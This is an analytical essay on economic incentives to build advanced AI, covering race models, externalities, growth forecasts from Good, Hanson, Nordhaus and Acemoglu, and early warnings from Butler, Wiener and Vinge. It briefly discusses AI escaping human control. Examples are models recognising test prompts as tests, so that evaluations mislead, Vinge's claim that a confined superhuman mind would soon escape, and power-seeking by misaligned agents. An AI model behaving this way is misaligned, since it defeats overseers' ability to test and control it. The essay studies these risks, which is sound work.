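# Economic Incentives to Build Advanced AI: Whether They Were Foreseen and What That Shows About Risk

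## What the argument from economic incentives says

The argument from economic incentives holds that people will build powerful artificial intelligence even if it is dangerous, because it will be worth so much to whoever has it. Writers on AI risk usually use it as one part of a doom argument, meaning an argument that building advanced AI is likely to end in human extinction or permanent loss of control. Advanced AI means AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as skilled people. Some economists consider AI more capable than this. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) discusses AI that would eventually outperform humans at every economically valuable task, and reports predictions for it that range from extinction to an age of abundance. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects,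 such as a future in which people live on but never again decide anything important.

Economic incentives may explain why people would build advanced AI even if it could kill everyone, including them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect catastrophe, discuss this question in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, a companion to their book. One answer they consider is that each person is following an incentive. An engineer may think that the world will probably end whatever any one employee does, and that they might as well earn a large salary in the meantime. Elon Musk reasoned similarly in June 2025, when he said that AI was coming with or without him and that he would rather take part than watch.

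Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who are close to certain of disaster, accept this reply only in part. They think money explains some of the behaviour, but they put more weight on ordinary failings: researchers get used to high risks, founders overrate their own plans, and some people who talk about the end of the world don't quite believe in it.

### The chain and its weak points

Set out in full, the argument has five links.

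1. Machine intelligence is very valuable.
2. Because it is valuable, money flows into building it.
3. Several builders compete to get there first.
4. Under that pressure they release systems before anyone understands them well.
5. Some of those systems escape human control, and nobody can get it back.

Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* presents a strong version of the argument. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) In its scenario, business rivals and opposing armies hand more and more decisions to machines because they "cannot afford not to", until people control very little. But each step in the argument is a separate claim, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

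The claim about value could fail if AI turned out to be less useful than people hoped. It could also fail if the money lay in AI other than agents, the systems at the centre of worries about control. Agents pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, noted that translating languages or classifying proteins does not seem to need an agent. He still expected agents, mainly because so much of what people want done, from running a company to designing an experiment, consists of planning towards a goal. That looks right so far. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to produce, reports that agents that can plan have become a major focus of development.

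Value does not guarantee investment, either. The maker of a very valuable technology can still earn little from it if competitors copy it quickly and price cuts pass the gains on to customers. Investors who expected that would hold back, but they have not done so yet. Developers have announced data-centre projects worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Competition is the link that economists have studied most closely, and it can break in a surprising place. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose, at every moment, how fast to develop AI. Safety knowledge advances on its own at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. While the more capable firm stays level with safety or behind it, nothing can go wrong. Once it pulls ahead, a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good becomes possible, and a wider gap never makes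 it less likely. Until then each firm earns

exp(αA − βB),

where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β, which is above zero. A firm therefore gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but if both advance equally, both earn more.

When the risk of disaster is low, the two firms race for ever. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone), and the leader pauses until safety catches up or its rival does. At intermediate levels, either outcome can occur. Danger can therefore restrain rivals even if they care only about profit. However, the firms in the model know how large the danger is. Real firms that underestimated it would presumably keep racing, as in the low-risk case. Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while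 can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

The fourth link concerns release. A product that visibly misbehaves is hard to sell. Carlsmith gives the example of a house-cleaning robot that kills cats, and adds that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly, not counting cancelled orders. The blog Cold Takes also accepts that developers need some level of safety before they can sell anything, but warns that safety is unusually hard to measure in AI while the incentives to scale up are strong. The fourth link therefore depends on systems looking safe in testing when they are not. There is some evidence that this can happen. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, so their behaviour during testing may be a poor guide to their behaviour in use.

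Loss of control is the link in the argument that economic incentives explain least. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for it. The systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm. Profit can explain why a company would build a capable system and why a customer would connect it to bank accounts or a power grid. It does not explain why the system would use that access to harm people. Doom arguments usually attribute that to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. A company that skimps on safety research may leave misalignment in place, but the tendency has to come from the technology and the way people train it.

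This kind of argument is weaker than it sounds because all five steps must hold. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all five held would be about 33 percent. Carlsmith multiplied out a six-premise version and got about 5 percent by 2070, an estimate he later raised to more than 10 percent. But this calculation leaves out other routes to the same outcome. A single builder with no rivals could still release a system too early, and people could give up control gradually without any machine seizing it. If the step about competition failed, the danger would therefore be lower but would not disappear.

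### Incentives to build, to deploy and to save on safety

The phrase "economic incentives" covers three separate things, and evidence for one of them is often taken as evidence for all.

Developers can have an incentive to build a dangerous system without wanting the feature that makes it dangerous. Carlsmith gives the example of tables. If people pay well for tables, and the cheapest way to make one uses flammable wood, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though customers would happily take fireproof ones. Similarly, developers might end up with scheming, strategic agents because the cheapest training methods happen to produce them.

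An incentive to deploy is a reason to move a system out of the laboratory and give it influence in the world. Profit is one such reason, and Carlsmith also lists national power, prestige, the hope of curing diseases and the fear that somebody else will deploy first. People can have reasons to build a system without having reasons to deploy it. A government might build a system and keep it locked away, and someone who made a doomsday virus would have no commercial reason to release it. The line between building and deploying is less firm for AI, since a capable enough system might break out of a test environment that its makers never meant it to leave.

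An incentive to spend less on safety does not follow from the other two. Airlines have strong incentives to buy and fly planes, but also to prevent crashes, because crashes drive passengers away. Carlsmith makes the same point about drug companies, which compete hard to be first but have not raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and the market keep standards up.

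The argument that AI will go differently rests on competition between companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company cuts its testing to release sooner and the others match it to keep their place, leaving all of them with less safety than they wanted and much the same position in the race. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) acknowledges that companies may have a profit motive to make AI safe, if customers demand it or companies want to avoid costly regulation, but warns that fierce competition may distort this calculation. OpenAI shared the worry, writing in its charter that the late stages of development could become a race without time for adequate precautions.

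Huge spending on data centres is good evidence that companies have an incentive to build advanced AI, but little evidence about whether they will cut corners on safety.

### Private value and social value

Suppose a factory makes $10 million a year in profit and pours waste into a river, which costs fishing crews and towns downstream $14 million a year. The factory's private value, meaning its value to its owner, is $10 million a year, but its social value, meaning its value to everyone combined, is minus $4 million. The $14 million is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. The owner will keep the factory running unless a law, a tax or a lawsuit makes them pay for the damage.

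Externalities can also be positive. A company whose AI helps to find a cure will keep only a fraction of what the cure is worth to patients. Private value can therefore be less than social value, and slowing AI down would delay some of these wider benefits.

Economists have applied the idea directly to AI risk. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that companies keep the private gains from frontier development but do not factor the costs of catastrophic risk into their decisions about what to release and how far to scale. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) traces the same textbook problem to the economist Pigou in 1920 and observes that it takes a distinct form when the harm would be catastrophic and would strike all the builders together.

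That difference matters, because the owner of this factory drinks from the river too. Carlsmith raises it as a flaw in his own comparison with carbon emissions, where the polluter suffers little and late. His answer is that one company's decision may add only slightly to the total risk, and that small additions from many companies can mount up. Some invented numbers show how this could work. Say that a release would earn its developer $1 billion, and that a disaster would cost the developer everything it has, $10 billion. In money terms the release pays as long as it adds less than 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster. Now say that the same release is worth $5 billion to the world as a whole and that the disaster would cost the world $100 trillion. For the world, the limit is 0.005 percentage points. At any risk between those two limits, a developer that has counted its own ruin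 correctly will still go ahead, and everyone else has good reason to object. (People who put a higher price on their own lives will accept less risk, of course, though Carlsmith points out that plenty of people have risked death for glory or a cause.)

Rivalry adds to this but is not the only source of trouble. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three pressures in its model of the race: discounting (the preference for earlier gains), the externality from a shared hazard, and the contest between rivals. A deal that ended the contest would not reduce the discounting.

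### Three questions about the incentives

The incentive premise is the claim that there will be strong commercial or strategic reasons to build and deploy advanced AI despite the danger. It raises three questions that are easy to confuse.

Some people said before the boom that advanced AI would be valuable. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, published two years before ChatGPT, the historian Michael Bess argued that humanity should refrain from building superintelligent machines unless they proved reliably stable and obedient, but conceded that strong incentives would override that restraint (Bess 2020). Yudkowsky and Soares say on another *If Anyone Builds It* page that they and others with no commercial stake were warning against a race years before today's AI companies existed. Deciding whether such statements were real forecasts, and whether they got the size and timing right, requires checking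 the historical record.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional, so it can be true even if nobody ever builds superintelligent AI. Predicting that everyone will die also requires the premise that somebody will build it, and economic incentives are the usual reason for thinking so. Curiosity and ambition might be enough, but anyone who leaves out the incentives needs another explanation of why people fail to stop.

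The history of electricity gives reason to be cautious about treating a correct forecast as support for the conclusion. In the late nineteenth century, anyone could have predicted that electric power would be enormously valuable, that capital would pour in, that companies would fight over the market and that they would wire up cities before engineers had mastered the hazards. All of that happened, and people died of shocks and fires. The rivalry even gave companies a reason to advertise danger. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, paid an engineer to electrocute dogs to discredit his competitors' alternating current. The first four links of the argument therefore held for electricity, but the fifth did not, because nobody lost control of it.

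The incentive premise was thus as true of electricity as it is of AI, so it cannot by itself show that AI is dangerous. The evidence for danger has to come from what is special about AI, above all misalignment and the difficulty of correcting a capable agent that resists correction. If that evidence is good, the incentives make the problem much worse, because people cannot be counted on to decline to build advanced AI.

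### The main camps

In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini sketches a spectrum of views from "accelerate AI at all cost" to the expectation of doom. It helps to separate three groups when discussing incentives.

Those who expect catastrophe, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, think that people will build advanced AI and will be unable to control it.

People who expect great value and manageable risk from AI often accept the incentive premise and draw the opposite conclusion from it. The economist Joshua Gans argues that AI's economic value is so high that nobody is slowing it down, and that this directly conflicts with the idea that a superintelligent machine would kill people because it saw them as a threat to its existence (Gans, in *I think we will be ok*). This argument addresses only one version of the danger. Carlsmith's version does not require a machine to feel threatened, because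 power is useful for almost any goal it might have.

Some people doubt the argument's first step, that advanced AI would be very valuable. Bengio and colleagues report that some economists expect only modest effects on the overall economy, while others expect sharp falls in wages and employment if AI surpasses people at nearly every task. Much of that disagreement is about whether AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable tasks more cheaply than people can.

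## Why machine intelligence was expected to be worth so much

People could estimate the value of machine intelligence long before anyone knew how to build it, because they already knew roughly what human intelligence was worth. Employers pay for it, and occasionally one person's ideas change the fortunes of whole countries. Anyone who assumed that a machine could do the same work could use that value as a starting point.

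### Good's megakeynes

The British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), measured the value of such a machine in units of the economist John Maynard Keynes. C. F. Carter had estimated that Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good was interested in an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that could far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and suggested that it might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much. In powers of ten:

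- a millikeynes is £10^8, or £100 million;
- a keynes is £10^11;
- a megakeynes is £10^17.

Good raised his estimate of the machine's value from one keynes to a million because he thought it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, not because he had studied a market.

He doubted, however, that the machine would attract more than a millikeynes (£10^8) in funding, and thought even that might be hard to raise before it existed. A stake of £10^8 on a prize of £10^17 breaks even if the chance of success is one in a billion, so by that standard almost any serious attempt was worth funding.

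But this calculation assumes that the prize is positive, and Good had written that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might make the human race redundant. Let q be the chance that a finished machine does good rather than harm, and suppose the harm would be as large as the benefit. The expected value of finishing the machine is then (2q − 1) megakeynes. If q is 0.6, the break-even chance of success is still only five in a billion. If q is 0.5, the expected value is zero, so no chance of success would justify the project's cost, however large the estimated benefit.

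Good foresaw the value of an ultraintelligent machine better than he foresaw its funding. He thought that simulating every neuron in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars each. A millikeynes was about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, roughly 350 times too little to pay for this. He expected impressive joint work by people and computers to attract large grants by about 1980, but he did not predict that investors would commit hundreds of billions of dollars before anyone had built an ultraintelligent machine.

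The megakeynes also measures value to society, which can be very different from what the person who creates it earns. If Carter was right, Keynes created £100,000 million of value but collected almost none of it. A company deciding whether to build a machine cares about what it can charge, so Good's figure is a better argument for public funding than for expecting a commercial race.

### Whether people are cheaper

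Some people doubted that the machine would be worth its cost. B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money, which could then design even better machines. His reply depends heavily on the factor of two, but he gave no argument for it.

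A better reply is that machines can be copied, which holds even if they are not superhuman. Bowden had compared one machine with one brain. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson supposed that the first machine with a human mind's abilities might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands or less. Each person takes about twenty years to raise and educate, but a copy of a trained machine needs no training of its own.

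### Hanson's growth model

In his late-1990s paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson worked out how cheap machine workers would affect a whole economy. He starts with jobs that complement each other, meaning that doing one better makes the others more valuable. When machines made cars cheap in the 1920s, for example, the people who designed cars earned more. Machines can also substitute for people, as cars did for saddle makers. Wages rise or fall depending on which effect is stronger.

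At first, computers are expensive and do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. Wages rise with output per person, as they have for most of the industrial era. Computers keep getting cheaper until a machine that can do a human job is profitable to buy. Investors then build as many of these machines as they can profitably use. Human workers can no longer charge much more than a machine costs, so wages fall as fast as computer prices, possibly below what a person needs to live on. People who own a share of the machines can still grow rich.

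In the simplest version of the model, the economy's steady growth rate is

g = (a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ).

In this formula, a is the growth rate of general technology, h is the growth rate of the human population, and c is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights α, β and γ measure how much human labour, ordinary capital and computers contribute to output. Hanson chose values he considered conservative: 1 percent a year for a, 1.5 percent for h, and computer prices that halve every two years, which makes c about 35 percent. He set β at 0.5. When machines become able to do human jobs, the weight on human labour moves to computers.

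| Who does the work | α | γ | Growth per year | Output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, with ordinary computers | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Mostly machines, with some jobs only for people | 0.05 | 0.22 | about 31% | 27 months |
| Machines in every job | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |

The tenfold jump has two sources. The top of the fraction grows about fivefold, because inputs with a quarter of the weight in production used to grow with the population and now improve as fast as computers do. The bottom roughly halves, because the economy can now manufacture workers and use extra output to make more of them.

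Hanson also built a version in which machines take over work gradually. His IEEE Spectrum essay compares this to a rising sea. The tasks machines do are under water, the tasks people do are on higher ground, and the shoreline moves inland as computers improve. Even a steady rise can flood a wide plain very quickly. In one of his examples, machines go from doing a quarter of all types of job to three quarters in four years.

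The exact growth rate is less reliable than its direction. If computer prices halved every four years instead of every two, the formula would still give about 25 percent a year with machines in every job. But in a variant Hanson tried, where technology improves with practice, lowering the weight on human labour from 0.25 to 0.24 made growth accelerate without limit. A model this sensitive to one number is a poor guide to what would actually happen. It is more useful for showing why replacing workers differs from giving them better tools.

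About 25 years later, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to such growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They concluded that AI that can broadly replace human labour could plausibly speed up growth about tenfold, and that none of the objections decisively ruled this out.

### The wage bill as a ceiling

A rough upper limit on the market for machine workers needs only two numbers. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which uses forecasts from the International Monetary Fund, puts world output at $123.6 trillion this year. The International Labour Organization (2025) put labour's share of world output at 52.4 percent in 2024. That share covers wages, benefits and employers' social contributions, and Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains that it also includes what self-employed people earn by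 their own work. Multiplying the two gives

$123.6 trillion × 0.524 ≈ $65 trillion a year.

A company that took over 1 percent of this work at its present price would bring in about $650 billion a year.

This total is the most anyone could earn by replacing today's workers at today's wages, and actual revenue would be much lower. It includes the wages of bricklayers and nurses as well as programmers, so it is too high for AI without capable robots. Competition between developers would also push prices down. But people would buy more of many services if they were cheap, and the total leaves out work that no human can do at any wage.

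The calculation was just as easy when Hanson wrote the IEEE Spectrum essay. World output was then about $50 trillion a year, so a similar labour share would have put labour income at roughly $26 trillion.

It also shows that little of Good's megakeynes came from work that anyone would pay for. An income of $65 trillion a year for ever, discounted at 5 percent, is worth about $1.3 quadrillion today. A megakeynes was about $280 quadrillion at the 1965 exchange rate, more than 200 times as much even before allowing for inflation. The rest was the value of human survival, which no company could charge for.

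### Tasks that stay slow

Economists who expect less from AI often point to tasks that machines would leave undone. A builder who gets architectural drawings instantly still has to wait for the concrete to set. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls such tasks "weak links".

The mathematics depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. If it is below one, even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. Suppose it is one half, and all tasks matter equally. Total output Y is then the harmonic mean of the output y of each task:

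1/Y = the average of 1/y.

If every task starts at y = 1 and machines then do half of them without limit, the average of 1/y falls to one half, so total output only doubles. If all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and double what gets done there, total output quadruples. That gain would be extraordinary, but it would happen only once, whereas Hanson's economy keeps doubling every 18 months.

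Jones and Tonetti fitted a more detailed model of this kind to American data. They estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, 87 percent of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. This suggests that better machines help most when they spread to new tasks. If AI continues the historical pattern, their model gives growth of only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If instead the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060. The paper is preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT which tasks were automated when, a measurement they call "heroic".

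Bottlenecks do not always rule out explosive growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model with bottlenecks in which growth still exceeds 30 percent a year once machines do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The model's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, close to the one half in the example above.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs that explosive growth had already begun. He showed that growth can accelerate without limit only if the elasticity of substitution between information and other inputs is above one. His simulation assumes an elasticity of 1.25 and computers and other capital that improve by 10 percent a year, and growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages also soar, unlike in Hanson's model, because machines never become perfect substitutes for people.

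Nordhaus then ran six tests on American data, mostly up to 2014 or 2015. Two weakly supported the idea that an explosion was approaching: capital was taking a growing share of income, and information technology was becoming a larger part of capital. But productivity growth was not speeding up, capital was not growing ever faster relative to output, and measurement errors did not seem to be hiding a boom. The evidence on substitution was ambiguous. Extrapolating from the two positive tests, he estimated that growth would not reach 20 percent a year for a century or more.

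These tests are good evidence that nothing dramatic had started by 2015, but much weaker evidence about when it might start. In Hanson's simplest model, growth stays at an ordinary 4.3 percent and wages keep rising until a machine worker pays for itself, so an economist looking for accelerating growth the year before would find none.

The argument about bottlenecks has survived rapid progress in AI itself. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, yet consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than anything above 10 percent. They argue that double-digit growth would require all of the following:

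- automation that spreads quickly through the whole economy;
- continued heavy spending on the things that machines make, rather than a shift towards things they can't;
- customers for the extra output, and companies willing to invest in producing it;
- no AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value;
- research automated well enough to make technology itself advance explosively.

Moll and Imas also point out that people underestimate how large growth of 4 to 5 percent a year is. An economy growing 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years. They have bet money that American output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

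Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, cover much of the range between these views. In their three scenarios, AI makes American output in 2030 larger by 1.6 percent, 8.3 percent or 32 percent than it would have been otherwise. In the extreme case, growth reaches 15 percent a year and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Even in the extreme one, faster research adds less than 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, because research still has to wait for physical tasks. Good's machines that design better machines therefore contribute very little to the result. (The model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so the true effect could be larger.)

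### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known small estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who has since won a Nobel Prize. In 2024 he calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, by only about 0.66 percent over ten years. The formula multiplies four numbers:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066.

Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying four numbers: the share of the economy in tasks that AI could affect, the share of those tasks that would be profitable to automate, the average cost saving, and labour's share of the value produced. The first two multiply to give 4.6 percent, the share of all tasks that he expected AI to take on within the decade.

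The result depends almost entirely on the inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares these inputs with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula in 2024, and those of Korinek and colleagues, who used a similar one.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of economy affected | 20% | 60% | 50% |
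| Share of that automated | 23% | 50% | 60% |
| Saving on each task | 27% | 40% | 0.80 (in logarithms) |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| Gain in productivity | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

Each of Acemoglu's inputs is within about a factor of three of Aghion and Bunel's, but together the differences make one result ten times the other.

Acemoglu said in Fortune (2024) that the estimate would prove too low if models could soon do far more than 4.6 percent of tasks, or if AI transformed the process of science, but he thought neither likely. His view has barely changed since. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June he still expected a gain of roughly 0.55 percent over ten years. In an essay the next month, which the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) published in translation, Acemoglu wrote that AI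 had yet to show up in productivity statistics and might fully replace less than 5 percent of work within a decade. He gave the example of speech recognition. Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already 95 percent accurate in 1997, but consumers gained little from the technology for the next twenty years.

Acemoglu's case is now stronger on adoption than on capability. If Moll and Imas are right that capabilities are exploding, models can already do much more than he assumed, and the open question is how fast organisations will adapt to use them. His formula also estimates only what AI will do within ten years, while Hanson asked what would happen once machines could do nearly every job. Both could be right if such machines come late or spread slowly.

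Even the small estimate, 0.66 percent, is large enough to matter for the argument from incentives. Voronoi's figures put American output at $31.8 trillion in 2026, and 0.66 percent of that is about $210 billion a year. Most people would hardly notice such a gain spread over a whole economy, but it would be a great deal of money for a handful of companies that could keep much of it. It may not be enough to justify what they spend.

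Acemoglu also thinks that companies would pursue automation even where it was not the most valuable use of AI. In the Huxiu translation, he blames the big technology companies' existing business models, a concentrated market that holds back newcomers, an ideological attachment to superhuman machines, and technology leaders who underrate human skill. If he is right, companies could still have an incentive to build AI even if it proved less valuable than expected.

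### What followed from the premises, and what depended on timing

Anyone who assumed that machines would eventually do most human work for less than people are paid could have concluded that those machines would be worth trillions of dollars a year. Figures for total wages were public, and software costs little to copy. The conclusion required no knowledge of neural networks or how to train them. Making the assumption was the hard part, and Bowden's objection shows that an intelligent person could grant it and still miss the consequence.

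Nobody could derive the date in the same way. Hanson's growth paper cites his own projection from economic history. Its median estimate was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, though he warned that the uncertainty was large. Nothing like that speedup has happened.

The size of the effect also depended on how AI arrived. In the IEEE Spectrum essay, Hanson guessed that the best chance of machine intelligence within a century was to scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer. Such copies would be about as good as people at most tasks, so they would take over most human work almost at once. The AI that companies built is much better at programming than at plumbing, so more of the slow work remains, and the bottleneck argument is stronger than it would have been for Hanson's copied brains.

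In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how fast AI would improve. There is not yet enough data to settle this disagreement. Korinek and colleagues observe that the muted effects on jobs so far fit both a future in which AI changes little and the very beginning of the extreme scenario, since almost all the divergence between their scenarios comes after 2027.

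## What early warnings said about incentives

The value of machine intelligence was easy to estimate decades ago, but it is less obvious that the people who warned about such machines noticed the incentive to build them. Their writings show whether they expected heavy investment, whether they expected the incentive to outweigh caution, and who they thought would build the machines. They also disagreed about whether AI would earn a lot of money for years before it became dangerous, a question that matters for judging the present boom.

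### Butler's satire

Samuel Butler, an English writer farming sheep near Christchurch, New Zealand, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a newspaper there in June 1863. He argued that machines were evolving and would eventually rule the people who made them. He thought that usefulness to people did for machines what natural selection does for animals. He wrote that machines were gaining ground "day by day" and that more people were spending their lives looking after them. He did not mention profit or investors. He called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

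In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a scholar in an imaginary country gives a reason why people might be unable to stop improving machines. The scholar argues that machines make people do their struggling for them, since anyone who fails to promote better machinery is "left behind in the race of competition" and may die. This is an early version of the claim that competition keeps people from acting cautiously, although the Erewhonians do act. They fight a civil war that kills about half of them, and they destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

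In *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, a letter to Charles Darwin, Butler explained that he had only wanted to show how someone can defend an absurd proposition with a little ingenuity and distortion, so it would be a mistake to read his argument as a sober forecast.

### Wiener and the automatic factory

In *Cybernetics* (1948), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that industry could have factories without workers as soon as it put in the kind of effort that had produced wartime radar. He objected to judging automatic machines by "the money they save", because he thought workers who compete with mechanical slaves have to accept a slave's terms.

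He also saw why refusing to help would achieve little. In a passage reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he warned that suppressing the new science would leave it to the "most irresponsible and most venal" engineers. Soon afterwards, he turned down a large corporation that asked him for advice on automatic control. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he told the head of the American car workers' union that his refusal was not enough, because it was "merely a question of time" before somebody else gave industry the same advice. He offered to support the union if it tried to suppress the ideas, or if it got ahead of the corporations by helping to make the machines and keeping the profits for labour.

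In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener estimated what the machines would cost. A computer for advanced mathematics cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but much of that went to design, because nearly every machine was a new model. He thought that with moderate mass production, a computer good enough to run a factory would cost a few thousand dollars. Industry would therefore buy the new tools wherever they promised quick profits, "irrespective of what long-time damage they can do". An owner could take the profit and get out before the crash. Wiener guessed that this would take ten to twenty years in peacetime and less than five after the start of a major war. By the revised edition he was somewhat less gloomy, because he had met business managers who took the social dangers seriously.

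Wiener was right about the incentive to automate, and automation spread. But the mass unemployment he predicted, which would make the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke", did not follow.

Wiener's best-known warning about control, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), hardly mentions money. He argued that a machine can act faster than people can understand what it is doing, so they may not know that they should switch it off until it is too late. In one of his examples, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles that nobody will buy. This is close to the modern idea of misalignment, but the article does not argue that profit would push people into giving up control.

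### Vinge's argument

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science, did make that connection. His paper *Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because he thought our existing models of human affairs would stop working.

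In a few lines, Vinge argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage, he thought, that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Wiener had said much the same about suppression 45 years earlier, when discussing engineers and factories. Vinge applied the argument to governments and to machines that might wipe out humanity.

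The argument's main strength is that it assumes only that a company or an army will want each successive improvement, not that anyone wants a superhuman machine. Banning only superhuman machines would therefore leave the reward for each smaller step in place.

But "merely assures" is too strong. A ban lets someone else take the lead only if they can do the work, want to, and are beyond the ban's reach. If every government were terrified, they would have good reason to agree on a common ban and enforce it. Vinge did not explain why this would fail. Perhaps he thought governments would cheat, or the research would be too cheap and scattered to police.

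Vinge then considered whether people could build such machines safely. Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about nanotechnology, had argued that they could confine a superhuman machine and still use its results. Vinge replied that it would soon escape. A mind that runs a million times faster than the people confining it has about 19,000 years to plan an escape for every week that they experience. The alternative was to build rules into the machine's mind, but Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to work would leave it clearly less able than a machine without them. He added that "human competition would favor the development of the more dangerous models".

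That remark contains much of the modern case that caution will lose to competition. The case depends on whether safety measures make a product worse in ways customers care about. Requiring an assistant to ask permission before every action would make it slow, and a rival without the rule might sell better, but a rule against lying to its owner could make it more attractive to buyers. Vinge gave no evidence about how much the necessary rules would reduce a system's abilities, so he described how caution could lose without showing that it must.

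Vinge also expected that in the years before the Singularity, machines would take over higher and higher-level jobs, until old predictions of technological unemployment finally came true. He noted that portable devices for using computers and networks were already attracting a lot of effort because they fitted "so well with known economic advantages". But he thought the last step would be sudden and would probably surprise even the researchers who took it, who might protest that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

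A boom in profitable machines would not have convinced Vernor Vinge that the Singularity was coming. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers thought, he expected hardware improvements to level off in the early 2000s. In that case, commercial products might still be "awesome", but nothing would ever "wake up".

Vinge did not predict who would pay for the work or how much they would spend. He came a little closer in notes for a later talk (Vinge, 2005), where he wrote that there were very good arguments that banning research was "an exercise in futility". He also distinguished two kinds of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A soft takeoff would last years, and he saw many reasons to be hopeful about it. A hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours. He listed several possible causes of a hard one, including an innocent experiment,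 a military arms race and a "marketing coup", perhaps an accidental one.

### From Joy to Bostrom

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He wrote that companies were developing these technologies under global capitalism, with "its manifold financial incentives and competitive pressures", whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons. He still hoped for restraint. In a newspaper report on the essay, Markoff (2000) described it as a challenge to scientists and engineers to step back from advances that might threaten the species. Vinge had argued that restraint would fail because of similar pressures.

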